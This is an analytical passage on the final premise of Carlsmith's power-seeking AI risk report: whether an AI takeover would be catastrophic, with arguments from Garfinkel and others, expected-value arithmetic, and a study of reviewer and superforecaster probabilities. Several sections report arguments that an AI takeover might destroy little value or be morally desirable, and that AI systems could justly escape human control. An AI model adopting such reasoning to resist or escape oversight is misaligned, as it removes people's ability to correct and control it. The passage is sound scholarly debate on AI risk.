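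Aschenbrenner further suggested that the AI might have better values than ours. Carlsmith had doubts about moral convergence, and he also argued that AI rulers should be compared with humans who have access to similar cognitive abilities, for example through aligned AI systems that help them think. Such people might correct many of the mistakes that make today's humans look like poor guardians of the future. Still, he granted that someone pessimistic enough about where human civilization is heading could reasonably think a takeover would destroy much less value.

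### Humans as oppressors

Garfinkel's reason for such pessimism was that humans who stay in power might enslave AI systems, keep their numbers far below the moral ideal, or create systems whose conscious experiences are actively bad. He also thought humans would be very reluctant to give up power, so they would lose it only by accident. In that case, he wrote, accidental disempowerment might be morally desirable. Christian Tarsney, another reviewer, similarly found it plausible that in some disempowerment scenarios humans should have empowered the systems but didn't.

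This weakens the rationale Garfinkel had attributed to Carlsmith, that an accidental loss of power is unlikely to turn out better than an intended one. If humans would never give up power intentionally, the alternative to losing it accidentally is keeping it forever and possibly using it badly.

Humans could mistreat AI systems without being unusually cruel. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argued that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten humanity. The two aims could conflict because developers who want to keep a system under control may confine it, watch everything it does, rewrite its motives and delete it if the results are disappointing. Hardly anyone would think it acceptable to treat a person this way, however good the reasons.

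If humans spread this treatment across the galaxy, their future could be worse than no future at all. A takeover by the unconscious click-maximizers would then be an improvement, because it would replace vast suffering with an empty world. The final premise would be false even though the AI rulers created no value.

But an oppressed AI system that wins its freedom might not free anyone else. It may have justified complaints against its makers and still use power badly. It might care only about clicks, and it could run its own workers in worse conditions. Humans might also stop oppressing AIs. They have legally abolished slavery almost everywhere, and even if reform were slow, most of the long-run future would come after it. Garfinkel's objection is strong only if the oppression would last, or if humans would otherwise waste most of the future, for example by allowing very few AI minds to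 exist.

### The baseline future

In all these cases, how bad a takeover would be depends on the baseline future. If the future has expected value *A* under AI rulers and a positive expected value *B* in the baseline, a takeover destroys a fraction 1 − *A*/*B* of the future's value.

Suppose the AI future has a 10% chance of being worth 80 and is otherwise worth 0, so its expected value, *A*, is 8. If the baseline is 100, the takeover destroys 92% of the future's value. If the baseline is 20, it destroys 60%, and if the baseline is 8, it destroys nothing. So someone who expects little enough from humans can doubt that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe, even if they think there is a 90% chance that AI rulers would create nothing of value.

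*A* is higher if the AI rulers are conscious or only mildly misaligned. *B* is lower if humans are oppressive or if their values change for the worse, and the risk of such a change is part of what made the benign dictator attractive. Some considerations affect both. If thoughtful altruism is rare among minds of every kind, both futures are worth less than we might hope, and the fraction of value lost may hardly change.

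In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asked how much safer human values are than an AI's. He started from Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that value is fragile, meaning that a future optimized for slightly wrong goals could lose almost everything of value. In this extreme form of the problem with proxies, the world that best satisfies a slightly wrong goal may be no better, by the standard of the right goal, than a world picked at random.

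As stated, this reasoning applies to humans as well. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Yudkowsky suggested that a future would be ruined if people spent it in machines that simulate wonderful experiences, or replayed one perfect experience forever, but Carlsmith has friends who would be content with such futures. All these people might agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith called this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody had yet defended.

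Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip-maximizer, even with absolute power, and that a universe full of bliss in experience machines would be worth giving up a lot for if the alternative was paperclips. He also points out that people have never had to rely on sharing exactly the same goals. They live together partly because no one person can impose a single goal on everyone else.

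Division of power among people is a good reason to expect more from the baseline than a strict view of fragility suggests. If people divided the galaxy among themselves and only a fifth of them had values worth much, the future might still be worth 20 out of 100. A single ruler chosen at random from the same population would have a four-in-five chance of wasting everything. Dividing the galaxy among AI systems would help in the same way only if some of them had good values.

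A commenter on the essay objected to treating every powerful being with different values as a threat. The commenter pointed out that population growth also adds people who don't share our values and reduces each person's relative power, but doubted that life would be better with 800 million people than with 8 billion. The comparison is a reason not to measure the loss simply by humanity's share of resources. It doesn't show that AI successors would be like additional people, and the commenter acknowledged that things could go very badly if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

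None of this shows that the baseline is 100 or that it is 20. But Carlsmith's 95% depends on both a fairly hopeful view of human control and a bleak view of AI control, and the bleak view has received much more attention.

### The argument from choice

Carlsmith accepts that some AI systems might have moral status and that it may eventually be right for humans to cede power to them. As Open Philanthropy summarized his view for the reviewers, the point for now is to avoid losing power unintentionally. On this view, someone who hopes for wonderful AI successors should still oppose a takeover, because humans who keep control can study the question and hand over power later, while a takeover can't be undone.

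The invented numbers illustrate how strong this argument can be. AI rulers have a 10% chance of creating a future worth 80, and a future in which humans never hand over power is worth 20. If humans could find out in advance which kind of AI they were dealing with, and acted on the answer, they would cede power in the one case in ten where the AI would create the better future and keep control in the other nine. The expected value would be 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26, compared with 8 for an immediate takeover.

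The option to wait is valuable even to someone who expects AI rulers to do better than humans. If the human future is worth only 5, a takeover worth 8 is better than humans keeping power forever. But keeping power until the answer is known is better than either, because it is worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 5 = 12.5.

The weak point in the case for waiting is the assumption that humans would find the answer and act on it. Garfinkel expected them to be very unwilling to give up power, and people who profit from AI labour would have a strong motive to conclude that AI systems aren't ready to govern. In the example with a human future worth 5, waiting beats an immediate takeover only if humans have more than a 40% chance of recognizing good successors and stepping aside. Waiting would also leave the decision to later generations, whose values may differ from ours, and would prolong any suffering of AI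 systems.

The argument from choice also supports a slightly different claim from the final premise. It shows that letting AI systems take over before anyone understands them is a reckless gamble, and that doing so against people's will wrongs everyone who had a claim to be consulted. But the final premise is about how the takeover turns out, and a reckless gamble can turn out well. If a man bets his family's house on a horse without asking them, he wrongs them even if the horse wins and they keep the house.

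Recklessness affects the value lost only through the baseline, which is what the future would have been worth if humans had kept the choice of whether to hand over power. If they would have chosen well, that future was worth 26 rather than 20, and a takeover worth 8 destroys 69% of its expected value instead of 60%. If they would have refused every handover, losing the choice adds nothing to the loss, which stays at 60%. If we instead judge a catastrophe by how the future actually goes, one takeover in ten in this example leaves a future worth 80, four times what it would have been worth if humans had kept power forever.

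## How reviewers and superforecasters judged the premise

Starting in 2021, Open Philanthropy asked a range of researchers to review Carlsmith's report, and twelve of their reviews are public. The company Good Judgment later gave nearly the same questionnaire to superforecasters, people with a strong measured record of accurate forecasts. Most reviewers gave the final premise a probability fairly close to Carlsmith's 95%, while the superforecasters ended with a median of 40%.

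### The published reviews

In a questionnaire that summarized each part of the report, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for a rough probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. It wanted only "a loose sense of your epistemic relationship to the claim". To help reviewers turn a hunch into a number, a footnote explained that someone who thinks a claim is less than 10% likely would rather bet on a ten-sided die landing on 1 than on the claim. The reviewers knew Carlsmith's own answers, so his 95% for the final premise may have influenced theirs. Aschenbrenner wrote his answer as "50%? (vs. Joe's 95%)".

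| Reviewer | Final premise | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 98% | 65% |
| Neel Nanda | 98% | 9% |
| David Thorstad | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Eli Lifland | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 90% | 12% |
| Christian Tarsney | 80% | 3.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 1 | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous 2 | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
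| David Wallace | no answer | 2% |
| Nate Soares | merged with earlier premises | above 77% |

The median of the ten answers is 85%. The answers have little to do with how worried each reviewer was about AI. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought an existential catastrophe by 2070 was more likely than not, while Thorstad, a philosopher, put it at one in five million. Both gave the final premise 98%, even though their overall estimates differ by a factor of more than three million.

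Thorstad's total is so low because he gave the third premise 0.1% and permanent disempowerment 0.5%. He still rejects the argument at an early step, and argues in his 2026 paper that nobody has established a strong enough version of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He can consistently think that an AI takeover is nearly impossible and that it would be terrible if it happened.

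Soares's and Wallace's missing answers can be partly inferred from their other estimates. Soares gave 95% to a single premise that covered everything from the deployment of misaligned systems to existential catastrophe. A product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors, so this implies at least 95% for the final premise. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he agreed that the overall risk was at least 5% and called that number much too low. Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave answers to the first five premises that multiply to 1.7%. His overall estimate was 2%, so he seems to have given the final premise a probability at or near 100%.

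Carlsmith noted when he compiled the results that Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, may have misread the question. Each question begins "By 2070", followed by a list of conditions in capital letters. A reader who overlooks the conditions will instead estimate the unconditional probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070. That probability has to be lower than the probability of disempowerment, and Anonymous 2 gave far below 1% for disempowerment and far below 0.1% for catastrophe.

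Even the reviewers who clearly understood the question did not all consider the same set of scenarios. Aschenbrenner wrote that his 20% for disempowerment covered mostly the catastrophic kind, and that he would have gone below 50% on the final premise if he had included milder kinds. He called the 50% a "haircut" for the possibility that AI systems would have good values. Garfinkel assumed "some minimum level of seriousness" when he gave the third premise 15%, so he too had excluded some harmless cases before estimating the final premise.

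The fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, which excludes some other scenarios. Carlsmith told Garfinkel that AI systems might "outgrow" human institutions without damaging anything, for example by running a successful economy of their own and settling space much faster than humans. That would be one of the gentler ways for humans to lose control of the future, but the final premise does not cover it.

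Reviewers lowered their probabilities for mild cases at different steps, so it is safer to compare the product of their last two answers. This is the probability that disempowerment happens and is catastrophic, given that AI systems have caused the trillion dollars of damage. It is 93% for Kokotajlo, 38% for Carlsmith, about 23% for Garfinkel and 10% for Aschenbrenner. By this measure, Aschenbrenner is further from Carlsmith than his 50% on the final premise suggests, and much of the difference comes from his answer on disempowerment.

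### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy supported the superforecasters' review with a $231,000 contract that also paid for forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The project began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, and Open Philanthropy took over after the exchange collapsed. Carlsmith (2023) described how the panel worked and published the individual answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

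In September 2022, 21 superforecasters filled in the questionnaire individually. It contained one new question, about the "multiple stage fallacy". This is the worry that splitting a risk into many premises makes the overall probability estimate too low, because people forget to take the earlier premises as given or are reluctant to choose extreme probabilities. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined in. A last round of updates followed in May 2023, and the headline figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts at that time.

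| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | After discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficult | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
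| Overall probability stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Between the two rounds, the median estimate changed more for the final premise than for any other. Discussion may have changed people's minds, or the newcomers may have been more sceptical from the start, but we can't tell which from the medians.

The last two rows are stranger, because between the rounds the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2% while the forecasters' stated overall probability rose from 0.3% to 1%. The two figures don't have to match, since a different person can be the median on each question. Even so, by May 2023 the panel's probability of existential catastrophe was about twice the 0.5% that its first five medians imply for disempowerment alone. If the forecasters' overall view is closer to 1%, their answers to the separate premises, including the 40%, may well be too low.

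Another of the panel's forecasts suggests the same thing. The forecasters gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 through loss of control of AGI, if AGI exists by 2070. They gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so the two figures imply a risk of about 2.4%. The later deadline could explain some of the difference from 1%. But this question also combined the steps that the questionnaire had separated, so no forecaster had to judge the final premise by itself.

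The individual answers from September 2022 show why the median could fall so far. Of the 21 superforecasters, 10 were listed as AI experts and the other 11 as non-experts.

| Probability of the final premise | AI experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 2 | 7 |
| 50% to 78% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% or less | 6 | 2 |

Nine people were about as confident as Carlsmith, eight thought the premise was probably false, and only four were near the median. A median is unstable when answers split like this. If three of the nine most confident forecasters had moved to the bottom group, the median would have dropped from 76.5% to 35%. A few people changing their minds could therefore explain the fall to 40%, and that figure doesn't mean that a typical forecaster thought the odds were slightly worse than even.

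The experts' median was 20% and the non-experts' was 95%. If being labelled an expert had nothing to do with the answers, at least six of the eight low answers would still come from experts about 6% of the time. The gap is suggestive, but the panel was small and nobody seems to have planned the comparison. Some of the experts also probably misread the question, so the gap may not mean that people who know more about AI are less afraid of being ruled by it.

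### Signs of misreading

AI Expert 9 gave the final premise 10% and the whole argument 15%. This person's first five answers multiply to a 4.1% probability of disempowerment, and all six multiply to 0.4%. An existential catastrophe that requires disempowerment can't be more likely than disempowerment, so the 15% would conflict with the first five answers whatever probability this person gave the final premise.

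AI Expert 4's last four answers were 7% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment, 6% for catastrophe and 5% for the whole argument. These make little sense as conditional probabilities, because all six premises would then multiply to about 0.007%, some 700 times less than the stated 5%. They look much more like estimates of how likely each event is by 2070. If so, this forecaster thought catastrophe about as likely as disempowerment, and the 6% implies near-certainty that the final premise is true.

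Two non-experts' answers were also hard to interpret. Non-expert 10 put the final premise at 20% and the overall risk at "20% or around 0%". In Good Judgment's original data, Non-expert 8's answers to several questions were recorded as 0.01%. After reading Non-expert 8's written review, Carlsmith changed the answer on the final premise to "<.5% or 5%". The 76.5% median excludes this answer because it is not a single number.

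Dropping AI Experts 4 and 9 and Non-expert 10 as well raises the median to 95%, the same as Carlsmith's figure. This correction favors the premise, since all three gave low answers. Non-expert 1, who gave the final premise 98%, also stated a total (5%) higher than the product of their first five answers (2.9%), though by a much smaller factor. Dropping that person too lowers the median to 86.5%. A forecaster who distrusted multiplication might also have chosen a higher total on purpose, especially after a question about the multiple stage fallacy.

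Some of the low answers do seem to be intended. AI Experts 5 and 7 each gave the final premise 20%, and AI Expert 1 gave it 0.1%. All three experts' totals match the products of their answers. Without Experts 4 and 9, the experts' median is 35%, still well below the non-experts'. Misreading can explain part of the disagreement in September 2022, but some of it was real. It is harder to say how much misreading remained in May 2023, after the forecasters had had months to correct each other.

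### Whether Carlsmith should defer

By October 2023, Carlsmith had moved somewhat towards the superforecasters' views. He did not move further because their written arguments had not persuaded him much, their record is less proven on long-term questions, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does. In a footnote, he said he was even less inclined to defer on the final premise because it struck him as "substantially a matter of philosophy/ethics rather than empirical forecasting". He did not give a new probability for the premise.

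He is right that a good forecasting record is weak evidence of good ethical judgement. Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions whose answers eventually become known, and we can't find out how valuable a galaxy of contented AIs that maximize clicks would be by waiting to see what happens. But the premise also depends on very difficult forecasts about what AI systems would want, whether they would be conscious and what they would do with the people they had disempowered.

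Respondents to the questionnaire were asked for a single number, so the medians can't show whether the gap between 40% and 95% comes from different values or different predictions. Two people could agree that a takeover has a 60% chance of leading to an empty world and a 40% chance of leading to a world full of happy AI minds. If one thinks such minds matter as much as humans and the other thinks they don't matter at all, they will give the final premise 60% and 100%, and a forecasting record can't help decide between them. But if both value happy AI minds, and one puts the chance of an empty world at 60% while the other puts it at 95%, they disagree about the future, and a strong forecasting record should add some weight to an estimate.

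Insofar as the final premise is a forecast, Carlsmith's other reasons for not deferring to the superforecasters are weaker than they first appear. He suspected that successful forecasters' greatest advantage may be in how they weigh considerations, which is harder to argue about than which considerations matter. If so, their numbers could be informative even if their written arguments are unimpressive. He also acknowledged that if the superforecasters' agreement would have made him more confident about AI risk, their disagreement should make him at least somewhat less confident.

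If the premise is mostly an ethical claim, the philosophers' answers deserve more weight than the superforecasters'. Levinstein, Tarsney and Thorstad gave it 90%, 80% and 98%, which favours Carlsmith. But this is a sample of only three, and all of them had agreed to review the report for the foundation that employed its author, so they may not be representative.

### How much the premise matters

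Carlsmith's original total would fall from 5.1% to 2.2% if the superforecasters' 40% replaced his 95% for the final premise, and to 1.1% with the AI experts' median of 20%.

Most of Carlsmith's disagreement with the superforecasters is about premises other than the final one. His overall probability is about 25 times the product of their May 2023 medians. Their lower figures reduce the total by a factor of 8 for disempowerment, 2.6 for high-impact failures and 2.4 for the final premise, while their higher figures for the first three premises double it. If they had given the final premise 95%, the product of their medians would still have been only 0.5%.

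A factor of 2.4 is also small compared with Carlsmith's own uncertainty, since his estimates of the overall risk ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. The final premise could dominate the calculation only if its probability were close to zero. AI Expert 1's answer of 0.1% would reduce Carlsmith's total to about 0.005%, but it requires near-certainty that systems that seized power because of faulty objectives would leave most of the future's value intact.

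In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he announced only the new total. If he still gave the final premise 95%, the first five premises must have multiplied to more than 10.5%. Replacing the 95% with the superforecasters' 40% would lower the minimum total from 10% to a little over 4%, close to his original estimate of 5%.
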